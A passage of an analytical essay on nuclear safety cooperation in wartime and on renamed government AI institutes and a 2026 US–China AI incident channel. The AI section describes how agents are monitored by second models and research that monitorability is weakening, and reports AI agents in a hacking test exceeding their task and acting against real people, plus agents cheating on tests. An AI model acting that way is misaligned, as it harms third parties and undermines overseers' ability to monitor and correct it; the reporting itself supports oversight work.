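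- *More frequent reviews.* Plants now have a full review every four years. American plants had previously had a WANO review about every six years, alongside INPO's own evaluations.
- *Reviews of head offices.* WANO examines each company's management every six years, because executives decide how much money and attention safety gets. By 2018 every member had had at least one such review, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018).
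- *Grades.* After a review, WANO gives the plant a number that compares its safety with the rest of the world's, and tells the chief executive in confidence.
- *New reactors.* WANO opened an office in Hong Kong in 2012 to review reactors before they start up, since most new ones were in Asia. WANO's *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews Guideline* (2025) allows WANO, the IAEA or both to do this.

WANO is now also trying to catch declines in a plant's performance between reviews. Its *Overview of services* describes a system in which staff regularly check each plant's performance data to decide how closely to work with it. This makes it harder for a plant to prepare for one visit and relax for the next four years. But WANO still keeps the results private, so the reforms gave operators more information about their plants without giving the public much more.

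### Whether a club can discipline its members

Marshall called WANO "a kind of club", and critics doubt that a club can be strict with its members. The operators fund WANO and INPO, lend them staff and oversee their work. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that has long criticised the nuclear industry, has asked whether INPO can remain impartial under this arrangement. It has also faulted INPO and the NRC for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough.

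An accident at a badly run plant would hurt all the other operators, so they have a reason to keep its owner in WANO. Expelling the owner would not help much, because it would still have its reactors and the others could no longer send reviewers.

INPO can penalize operators without expelling them. A chief executive may be embarrassed in front of colleagues, and the company may pay more for insurance or have to answer to the NRC. WANO can also embarrass executives in front of their peers, but it has no single insurer or regulator behind it. Its influence on a plant therefore depends heavily on the chief executive who receives the report and the government that supervises the company.

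The oil spill commission concluded that an industry's self-policing can supplement government oversight but cannot replace it. It cited a voluntary programme, begun in 2004, in which American regulators let large investment banks assess their own risks. The regulator's chairman ended the programme as a failure in 2008, after the banks had badly misjudged the housing market. Nuclear operators have a better reason to be strict, because they share more of one another's losses than banks usually expect to. Even so, it was the NRC that made the hardest decision at Peach Bottom, to stop the reactors, and only Soviet authorities could have made that decision at a Soviet plant.

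## Reactor safety cooperation in wartime

On 4 March 2022 the Russian army seized the six-reactor Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine, the largest nuclear power station in Europe. Three years later Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. The treaties of 1986 and 1994 have no rules for either case because governments wrote them with accidents in mind, and the rules for soldiers come from the law of war instead.

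### What the law forbids

Article 56 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) forbids attacks on dams, dykes and "nuclear electrical generating stations" if an attack may release "dangerous forces" and cause severe civilian losses. The ban holds even if the station is a military objective, and it also covers attacks on other military targets at or near the station that could have the same result. *Dangerous forces* (Zeith and Giorgou, 2022), an analysis by two lawyers at the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that Article 56 does not let commanders weigh civilian harm against military advantage, although they normally may.

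A station loses this protection if it supplies power in "regular, significant and direct support of military operations" and an attack is the only feasible way to stop that. Zeith and Giorgou read this narrowly and do not count feeding a national grid that the army also uses, or powering an arms factory, as direct support. They add that an attacker may have to cut the electricity after it leaves the plant instead of hitting the plant itself. But a nuclear plant with its reactors shut down needs electricity from the grid to cool its fuel, so an attack on a distant substation can endanger it too, and Article 56 does not mention the grid.

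The article also covers only power stations. *Prohibition of military attacks on nuclear facilities* (Carlson, 2022) notes that the negotiators could not agree to include other nuclear facilities, so plants that enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel have only the general protection given to civilian objects. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel did neither. In 2019 Russia stopped accepting the authority of the protocol's fact-finding commission, which might otherwise have investigated who was shelling Zaporizhzhia.

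The IAEA's members tried to close the gap with resolutions, reproduced in the agency's *Prohibition of all armed attacks against nuclear installations devoted to peaceful purposes* (1991). In 1983 they called for binding rules to protect all peaceful nuclear installations. In 1985 they declared that any attack on one, or threat of attack, violated the United Nations Charter. After Chernobyl they addressed such attacks as a nuclear safety issue and warned of radioactive releases beyond the attacked country's borders. In September 1990 they added that an attack on a facility under safeguards would require the Security Council to act immediately.

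None of this was binding. Four months later, a coalition led by the United States bombed nuclear installations in Iraq during the UN-authorised war over Kuwait. Hans Blix raised the bombing with the agency's board, which did not discuss it. Governments worked on a treaty to ban such attacks at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, but never finished it. One concern was that a ban might protect plants making material for weapons.

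In 1988 India and Pakistan, despite their hostility, agreed not to attack any of each other's nuclear facilities, without exceptions. This was a broader ban than the rest of the world could agree on. Carlson reports that the two countries regularly exchange updated lists of their facilities.

### Zaporizhzhia under occupation

Two days before Russia seized the plant, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, gave the agency's board "seven indispensable pillars" of nuclear safety and security in wartime:

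1. Reactors, fuel pools and waste stores stay physically intact.
2. All safety and security equipment works at all times.
3. Staff can do their jobs and make decisions without undue pressure.
4. The site has secure power from the grid.
5. Supplies and transport reach the site without interruption.
6. Radiation monitoring and emergency preparations work on and off the site.
7. The plant can communicate reliably with the regulator.

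These came from the agency's existing standards, so Grossi was asking for nothing new. Liberatore reports that the war has fully or partly compromised all seven.

Shelling at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant intensified in August 2022 and damaged the power supply and the area where the plant stores used fuel. On 1 September Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, led a team to the site and left two staff members there. The agency has kept monitors at the plant since. Grossi also asked for a protection zone around the plant, while the UN secretary-general called for demilitarisation and a Russian withdrawal. Months of talks failed to achieve any of these.

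On 30 May 2023 Grossi brought a smaller request to the Security Council, consisting of five principles. The first is that nobody should attack the plant or attack from it. The second is that nobody should keep heavy weapons there, or soldiers who could mount an attack. The third and fourth are that nobody should put its outside power at risk, and that everyone should protect its essential equipment from attack and sabotage. The fifth rules out any action that undermines the other four. The principles do not address who owns the plant or require Russia to leave, which made them easier for Moscow to tolerate. Ukraine wanted them combined with a Russian withdrawal, and neither government signed anything.

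The monitors can report violations but cannot stop them. In April 2024 drones struck the site, hitting the roof of a reactor building. The team confirmed the damage and Grossi called the attack a violation of the principles, but the agency did not name the attacker. Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026) notes that each side routinely blames the other for endangering the plant. Declining to assign blame probably helps the agency keep its team there, but it also means that an attacker faces few consequences.

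The plant's greatest weakness is its supply of outside power. It had ten high-voltage lines before the war, according to the IAEA's *Update 343*. Its main line has been out of use since 24 March 2026 because of damage where it crosses the Dnipro river, the front line there (IAEA, *Update 346*, 2026). That left the plant with a single backup line.

The plant lost all outside power 12 times in the almost four years from the invasion to 13 December 2025 (IAEA's *Update 333*), then 16 more times in less than a year. The 15th loss came on 26 April 2026, the fortieth anniversary of the Chernobyl accident (IAEA's *Update 348*), and the 28th came on 25 November, according to World Nuclear News.

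After the November failure, staff ran two diesel generators, turned off the heating to save diesel and stopped the reactors' cooling pumps, planning to restart them whenever the water became too warm. They could do this because no reactor there has generated electricity since September 2022 and the nuclear fuel now gives off little heat. They have far more time to react than the crew at Fukushima had, so the danger is smaller than the number of power cuts suggests. They would have less time if Russia restarted a reactor, as its state nuclear company has said it wants to.

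The IAEA arranges local ceasefires so that engineers can repair the lines. Both armies stop firing around the damage while the engineers work and agency staff watch. The ninth ceasefire took effect on 5 December 2026 and allowed crucial repairs, according to Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026). By then the plant had enough diesel for more than ten days. It had just received 100 tonnes, reportedly its first delivery since March.

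### The strike on Chernobyl's shelter

Russian troops also occupied Chernobyl from the first day of the invasion until the end of March 2022. About 300 workers and guards could not leave and had to work extremely long shifts. Hinderstein describes how soldiers dug trenches in contaminated soil, which raised readings on sensors that had monitored the area since 1986.

On 14 February 2025 a drone hit the steel arch over Reactor Four. The arch had cost $2.6 billion and was supposed to last a century. Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied it. Radiation outside stayed normal, but the IAEA later found that the arch could no longer reliably confine radioactive material. Liberatore cites an estimate by the EBRD, the bank that manages the shelter's funding, that the repairs needed to restore full function by 2030 will cost at least €500 million. It is unclear whether Article 56 protects the site, because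 Chernobyl has generated no electricity since 2000.

The arch at Chernobyl was one of the largest joint projects to come out of the 1986 accident. Russia was among its donors, but that did not keep the arch out of the war.

### The attacks on Iran

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Nuclear facilities came under attack again in a new war after 28 February 2026 (*UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, Al-Monitor, 2026).

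Enrichment plants are dangerous mainly to people nearby. Fresh uranium contains almost none of the fission products that made Chernobyl's fallout harmful, and the gas in the centrifuges is more of a chemical hazard than a radioactive one. In June 2025 Iran's regulator told the IAEA that radiation outside the bombed sites had not risen, and monitoring stations in neighbouring countries also showed normal levels. The agency expected contamination inside the plant at Natanz but could not go in to measure it. Iran shared safety information during the bombing, but the agency could check only whether contamination had spread far from the sites.

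Access for safeguards inspectors then became part of the wider conflict. After the June strikes, Iran's parliament voted unanimously to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, which lawmakers considered complicit because it had not condemned the attacks. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo that September on how to resume cooperation, but NEI reports that Iran declared the agreement terminated in November, after the agency's board passed a resolution against Iran. In September 2026 the board reported Iran to the Security Council (IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026)).

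Western governments say that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out, and that Iran's highly enriched uranium has been unaccounted for since the strikes. Iran replied in November 2026 that talks on monitoring could not proceed under military threat (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Its ambassador argued that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring was blaming the victim, according to the state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran has a legal duty to admit inspectors, but it also worries that a detailed account of what survived could help an enemy choose its next targets.

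In the quarter before that exchange, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Iran had kept its civil reactor open to them but closed the sites that mattered most for weapons. These were safeguards inspections, so they show that Iran and the inspectors were still in contact, but not that anyone was working on the reactor's safety.

Mutual vulnerability may help explain why Israel and the United States spared Bushehr in the bombing, since a damaged reactor there could contaminate the Gulf, from which neighbouring countries take much of their drinking water. But they also had less reason to bomb the station, because it runs on Russian fuel and contributes little to any weapons programme.

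### Meetings, operators and data

At the IAEA's political meetings, governments have mostly condemned attacks by their rivals. In September 2025 Iran proposed a resolution against the June strikes on its nuclear facilities. Its co-sponsors were China, three other states and Russia, which was occupying Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. Iran then withdrew the resolution, citing American pressure (AFP's *Iran withdraws draft resolution to ban attacks on nuclear facilities* (2025)).

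In March 2026 the United States joined Russia, China and Niger in voting against an IAEA board resolution that called attacks on Ukraine's power grid a threat to nuclear safety. It was the board's seventh resolution on Ukraine since the invasion and the first that the United States had opposed, according to *US opposes IAEA board resolution condemning attacks on Ukraine's power grid* (Murphy, 2026). American officials called it unnecessary but said they still supported the agency's work in Ukraine. The resolution passed by 20 votes to four, with ten abstentions (AFP, *US opposes UN nuclear watchdog resolution on Ukraine power grid strikes*, 2026).

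That September, the agency's General Conference agreed on none of its five usual resolutions, including the one on nuclear safety, according to Russia's mission in Vienna (RIA Novosti, *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций*, 2026). Yet in April the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety had adopted a summary report despite their own dispute over Zaporizhzhia. Many of their delegates were regulators with reviews to finish, which may have made a compromise easier.

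WANO has kept both its Russian and Ukrainian members, which belong to different regional centres and so do not have to deal with each other directly. Because its reviews are confidential, outsiders cannot tell how often Russian and Western experts still visit each other's plants. Reviewing the Zaporizhzhia plant would be especially awkward, because WANO would have to decide whether to arrange the review with the Russian company running the plant or the Ukrainian company that claims it.

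Information from Ukraine has kept flowing, with gaps. In March 2022 the IAEA temporarily lost the automatic signals from its safeguards instruments at Chernobyl and Zaporizhzhia. But by spring 2026 it had published 348 numbered updates on the war, many based on what its own staff had seen. Anyone could read how many diesel generators were running at a plant on the front line in 2026, while foreign governments in 1986 had to rely on their own air filters for information.

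### Whether the separation held

Liberatore calls Russia's conduct the weaponising of civilian plants, and suggests that Moscow may be using fear of a disaster to gain territory and control of Zaporizhzhia's electricity. Iran also made access a bargaining chip by refusing to discuss monitoring while under threat, so on this reading nuclear safety is again tied to threats between states.

Russia and Ukraine, however, kept using the channels during the war. Their officials negotiated several ceasefires through the IAEA, and Grossi said in spring 2026 that both sides "continue to engage constructively" (IAEA, *Update 347*, 2026). They needed an intermediary that understood reactors and that both would allow onto the site, and decades of peacetime cooperation had produced one.

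The ceasefires are good evidence that a shared danger can make enemies cooperate, but weaker evidence that the rules restrain them. Both countries would suffer from a radioactive release at Zaporizhzhia with or without a treaty. If the seven pillars and the five principles had changed how the armies fought, the plant should have lost power less often over time, but it lost power much more often. The two sides cooperated to repair some of the damage, but this did not prevent further attacks.

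The negotiators of 1986 separated reactor safety from nuclear weapons, and that separation has lasted better than the protection of reactors from ordinary warfare, which was weak from the start. The separation is still recognisable in Iran, where inspectors can enter the power station but not the enrichment plants. Zaporizhzhia has no part in any weapons programme. The armies there are fighting over land and electricity, and reactors had only Article 56 and some non-binding resolutions to protect them in that kind of war.

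The monitoring mission also continues only because both sides allow it. Russia could keep the teams out of the plant, and Ukraine could refuse to let them cross the front. Besides improving safety, the mission probably benefits Russia by letting it deal with the agency as the power in charge of the plant, and Ukraine by placing independent witnesses inside it.

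## Government AI safety institutes renamed since 2024

AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, but several governments have set up national institutes that test advanced AI systems and advise ministers. Since early 2025, Britain and the United States have removed "safety" from their institutes' names, and two larger groups built around these institutes have dropped the word too. This matters for the nuclear comparison because rivals could cooperate on reactor safety only while it stayed separate from weapons. A government that treats AI accidents as a national security issue may find it harder to discuss them with an adversary. But governments can also rename an institute without changing its work much.

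| Date | Old name | New name |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2025 | AI Safety Institute (Britain) | AI Security Institute |
| 3 June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| December 2025 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| 29 May 2026 | AI Safety Institute Consortium (United States) | NIST AI Consortium |
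| Autumn 2026 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

### What the institutes do

The British institute opened in November 2023, after the world's first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, called it "the first state-backed organisation focused on advanced AI safety for the public interest", according to SC Magazine UK.

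The AI Security Institute mainly tests new AI models, which companies often let its staff use before release. The staff might check whether a model can guide a non-expert through making a dangerous virus, or break into a protected computer network. They also try to get around the safeguards meant to make it refuse. The institute tested more than 30 models in its first two years, but shared the results mainly within government and with the companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It also writes Inspect, free testing software that its American counterpart uses, and advises ministers. In November 2026 its directors wrote directly to the prime minister (de Zoete and Burnikell 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

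Britain's institute cannot require companies to give it access to their models. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it relies on the companies' goodwill and that changing this would take legislation. IAEA missions also come only by invitation, but their teams include experts from many countries, sometimes rival ones, whereas the institute's staff all work for one government.

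### Britain's move to security

Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute was being renamed the AI Security Institute. He was speaking at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of political leaders and defence officials. The government's official notice, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, carries the same date. The OECD's policy database entry, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), mistakenly dates the renaming to January 2025.

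The government's stated reason was that the new name reflects a "focus on serious AI risks with security implications". It gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples. Three tasks came with the name:

- A new team would study criminal misuse of AI together with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.
- The institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to assess whether advanced models could help with weapons research.
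- It would take a leading role in testing models from any country. Kyle told the conference that Britain would share these results with allies but could not discuss them publicly.

At the institute's launch in 2023, the government listed bias and misinformation among the risks the institute would study. When it renamed the institute, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle (2025) told the chair of Parliament's science committee that other programmes in the same department were dealing with those issues. The OECD's entry calls the mandate broader, which is true of crime and defence but not of social harms.

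Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with a new team and a new partner. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, made a better case for continuity, saying it had focused on security from the start. AI security usually means protecting a state from hostile use of AI and protecting AI systems from theft and attack, but Kyle used the term more broadly. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the institute's scientists also wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems would be "catastrophic". Loss of control is a central concern of AI safety, so the renamed institute kept part of its old subject.

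The government announced no change in the institute's budget or total staff. Kyle called the institute the largest government team in the world working on AI capabilities and risks. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg described it in 2026 as the best-funded government-backed AI body. Neither comparison shows whether the institute gained anything from the name change.

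### British work on loss of control in 2026

The institute's publications are better evidence than the minister's assurances, and many of its 2026 publications dealt with loss of control. The institute prioritized monitorability, roughly how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

Companies now let AI agents work through long tasks with little supervision. A common precaution is to have a second AI model monitor the agent. The monitor reads the agent's actions, such as the commands it runs, and often the reasoning text it writes while planning. If the agent starts to delete files it has no permission to touch, the monitor can block the command or call a human. This works only while the actions and reasoning text reveal what the agent is doing.

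*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 interviews with experts from companies, government, universities and NGOs to assess how such oversight would change. It warned that the foundations of this oversight would probably erode without intervention. The institute then tracked the problem in its tests of unreleased models. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

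Developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the summary published with that paper. They therefore depend on monitoring to catch misbehaving agents and work out what went wrong.

In August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents had gone beyond their task during a test of their hacking skills and taken sustained action against real people. Its staff had given the agents internet access to make the test realistic. They paused the riskiest tests, restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how they designed the tests. Most testing restarted at the end of September, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By the usual definitions this was a safety failure,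 since nobody intended the harm, and a security agency, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, helped to fix it.

The AI Security Institute has also studied subjects other than weapons and crime, including how AI models persuade people. In June 2026 it released a test of whether models identify themselves as AI when a user asks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* still describes it as dedicated to "AI safety and security research". All this supports Kyle's claim of continuity fairly well for loss of control, though nobody can know what the institute would have published under its old name.

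### The American centre

The Biden administration placed its AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce agency that develops technical standards. President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept it there but renamed it and gave it new tasks. He justified the changes in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

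Despite that complaint, national security comes up throughout the list. The centre is to test AI systems for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with companies. The old institute already did most of this work. It had signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and that November it began to lead a government taskforce on AI and national security.

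Other tasks changed its direction:

- assess the AI systems of adversaries, including possible hidden backdoors, and the state of international competition in AI
- guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments
- help to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards

The list does not include loss of human control. The phrase "demonstrable risks" might exclude it, or might come to cover it as incidents accumulate.

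The centre's published work since then reflects its new tasks. In 2026 it assessed two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It has also written about AI agents that cheat on tests, which is a safety problem regardless of which country built them. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It had already renegotiated its older agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). The centre has also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, evaluate AI.

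Chris Fall became director of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation in April 2026 and resigned about three months later, and the Commerce Department did not publicly explain why, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*. Arvind Raman took over on an interim basis. The department's 2025 statement gave no staff or budget figures.

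The centre has since been renamed again. At the end of September 2026, Trump said the government would officially call AI "superintelligence", because the word "artificial" did not describe it accurately (IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026)). *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. The centre's website is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* (NIST). Its six tasks are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", so only the name has changed, whereas in 2025 the tasks changed as well.

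### The network's move to measurement

Governments founded the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024 so that the institutes could compare methods. Its members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

The network took its new name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of measurement to keep pace with the technology. Britain became the network's coordinator. The notice announced no budget, staff or new members.

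The network had compared test methods from the beginning, so its new name removed a purpose more than it added a task. In February 2026 the members published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated tests. Later that year they met in Seoul and completed their first guide for independent evaluators. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide, which covers how to choose a test, how to draw out a model's full ability and how to keep results comparable. Two institutes can get different scores from the same model if one lets it work for longer or marks its answers more strictly, and each score is then of little use to the other institute's government.

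The technical label "measurement" moved the network in a different direction from Britain's institute. Members did not have to change their own institutes' names, and Australia, Canada and Singapore still have institutes with "safety" in theirs. The new label did not remove rivalry from the network either. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists American aims for taking part, including promoting practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

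NIST renamed its consortium of more than 280 companies, universities and other organisations for similar reasons, saying the name would reflect "newly expanded goals", among them promoting American AI. The consortium now has six groups. Four work on draft testing standards, ways to record risks, evaluation methods and templates for documenting AI systems. The fifth works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on flaws that could make language models unreliable for intelligence analysis, including bias and vulnerability to attack. The sixth is an earlier group on chemical and biological security that NIST restarted.

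NIST invited new members to its AI consortium and required existing ones to sign an amended agreement, but announced no budget. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the agency had published no records of the consortium's earlier meetings or achievements, so it is hard to tell how much of the work is new.

### Whether the word "security" helps

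Supporters of a security label can argue that governments spend more readily on security than on safety, and that companies and intelligence agencies will share more with a security body. There is little evidence for the claim about spending. Britain gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its institute in 2023, when the government was still talking about safety, so the institute's initial funding did not depend on the security label.

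Companies were already letting the British institute test unreleased models before 2025. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1. An official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The administration reversed the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and access returned after 17 days.

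The argument is more persuasive for partners inside government. Weapons experts know things that an independent safety institute could not easily learn, and the National Cyber Security Centre was useful after the accident in August. In the United States, dropping "safety" may also have kept the office open under an administration that disliked the word. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* describes the centre as continuing the institute's "core mission" with support from both parties. The agreements of May 2026 fit that view, although by then the White House was turning towards safety, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

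Critics respond that the names affect priorities. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, sees a shift from long-term risks and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. The American institute's new task list largely supports this. The British institute narrowed its agenda on bias, but not on loss of control. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objects to the partnership with the defence laboratory, which AI Now sees as a turn towards military uses of AI. AI Now considers those uses dangerous in themselves, partly because the models are vulnerable to cyberattack. An institute that works for military scientists may be slow to warn the public about these dangers.

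The change of name may matter less to China than to English speakers, because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and a literal Chinese translation of the British institute's old and new names can be the same. The institute's partners and audience are harder to overlook. Kyle announced the new name at a conference whose audience included Western defence officials, and said success depended on "the democratic world rallying together to maintain our leadership in AI". In securitization theory, this was only a partial move, because Kyle asked for no exceptional powers and said testing would not become a barrier to market access. But a Chinese company would still have good reason to hesitate before giving an unreleased model to an institute that shares its results with the Ministry of Defence and Britain's allies.

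Cavanaugh and Camilleri nevertheless think the institute could act as an honest broker on technical questions, because it belongs to neither of the two AI superpowers. Taylor's article in a British political magazine, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026), similarly credits it with keeping Britain in touch with both. But the institute depends on American companies for most of the models it tests, and the White House has shown that it can interrupt the supply.

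The network's guide may be easier to share with China. It describes how to run a test but contains no information about any particular model. Because it is public, Chinese evaluators can use it without joining the network or handing over a model.

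## The 2026 US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. The agreement is the closest AI equivalent so far to the 1986 nuclear notification convention, but it takes up only one sentence in each government's published text.

Chinese President Xi Jinping paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September and met President Trump at the White House on the 24th. Each government then published its own list of results. The White House published the American list as its *Fact Sheet* (2026). The Chinese list was published in Chinese as *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) and in English as Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI is the seventh of its eight points.

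### One agreement in two versions

The AI passages match almost word for word, to judge by the American text that Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes, so officials probably settled the wording together. Both passages announce a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. They differ in a few places:

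- *The name.* The American text calls the technology "super intelligence" or "SI", Trump's preferred term, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. The Chinese government's text has "AI" throughout.
- *The date.* The next exchange was to happen "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.
- *The dialogue's status.* In the American text the two countries have already established it. In the Chinese text they agree to do so.

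Both refer to a "next" exchange because officials had already held one. According to Chinese state radio's *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵* (2026), they discussed AI for the first time under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism shortly before the visit.

The difference in names probably matters little unless someone has to decide whether an incident counts. "Superintelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability, so a government looking for an excuse could argue that its misbehaving system was not superintelligent.

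Neither text defines an incident. The Chinese version uses *shijian*, a neutral word for an event, whereas the Chinese title of the 1986 convention uses *shigu*, which means an accident. The English word "incident" is just as broad as *shijian*, so the channel could be used to report deliberate attacks as well as accidents. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what the two sides would tell each other.

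### From Geneva to Manhattan

Officials from the two governments had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the US administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Chinese officials saw the dialogue mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, while the Americans approached it as a matter of national security and technology governance.

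The Trump administration showed little interest at first but changed its mind in spring 2026, when Anthropic's new model Mythos alarmed both governments. Officials quietly explored an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing that May, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The 1986 negotiations followed an accident that had already contaminated other countries' farmland, whereas the 2026 talks began because a system was powerful, so they were more likely to be about security from the start.

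News of a planned dialogue came out in July. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators distrusted American motives. They said Washington wanted to talk because it feared falling behind, and they expected it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in mid-September that he was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*). On 20 September he met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent compared AI to "any cross-border activity" and said the two leading AI powers needed to be more transparent with each other (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*).

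*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented the idea as a line of communication rather than anything like a treaty. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips, the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. As in 1986, the negotiators made progress by leaving out the part of the technology that mattered most to their rivalry. China did not respond publicly to the proposal that weekend, but both governments announced the channel within a week.

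### Shenzhen and after

The next meeting between Trump and Xi took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He described the channel as something they had agreed to establish, so it was presumably not yet working. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

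The two governments described the Shenzhen meeting differently. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account, reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told an American broadcaster the next day that the presidents had agreed on something more specific, that no major military operation should start without a human involved. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports agreement on "minimum guardrails", a phrase absent from the other two accounts.

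Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's reported remarks mention the incident channel or a separate round of the dialogue. There is therefore no evidence in either that the channel is operating, and it is unclear whether the round took place. The presidents' own conversation may have been the promised November exchange, as Yonhap had expected, officials may have met without announcing it, or the date may have slipped.

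Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centres. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said such measures would test the détente. The presidents still discussed AI safety, which is modest evidence that they can keep it separate from the dispute over chips. They were due to meet again in mid-December in Miami.

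### Beside the convention of 1986

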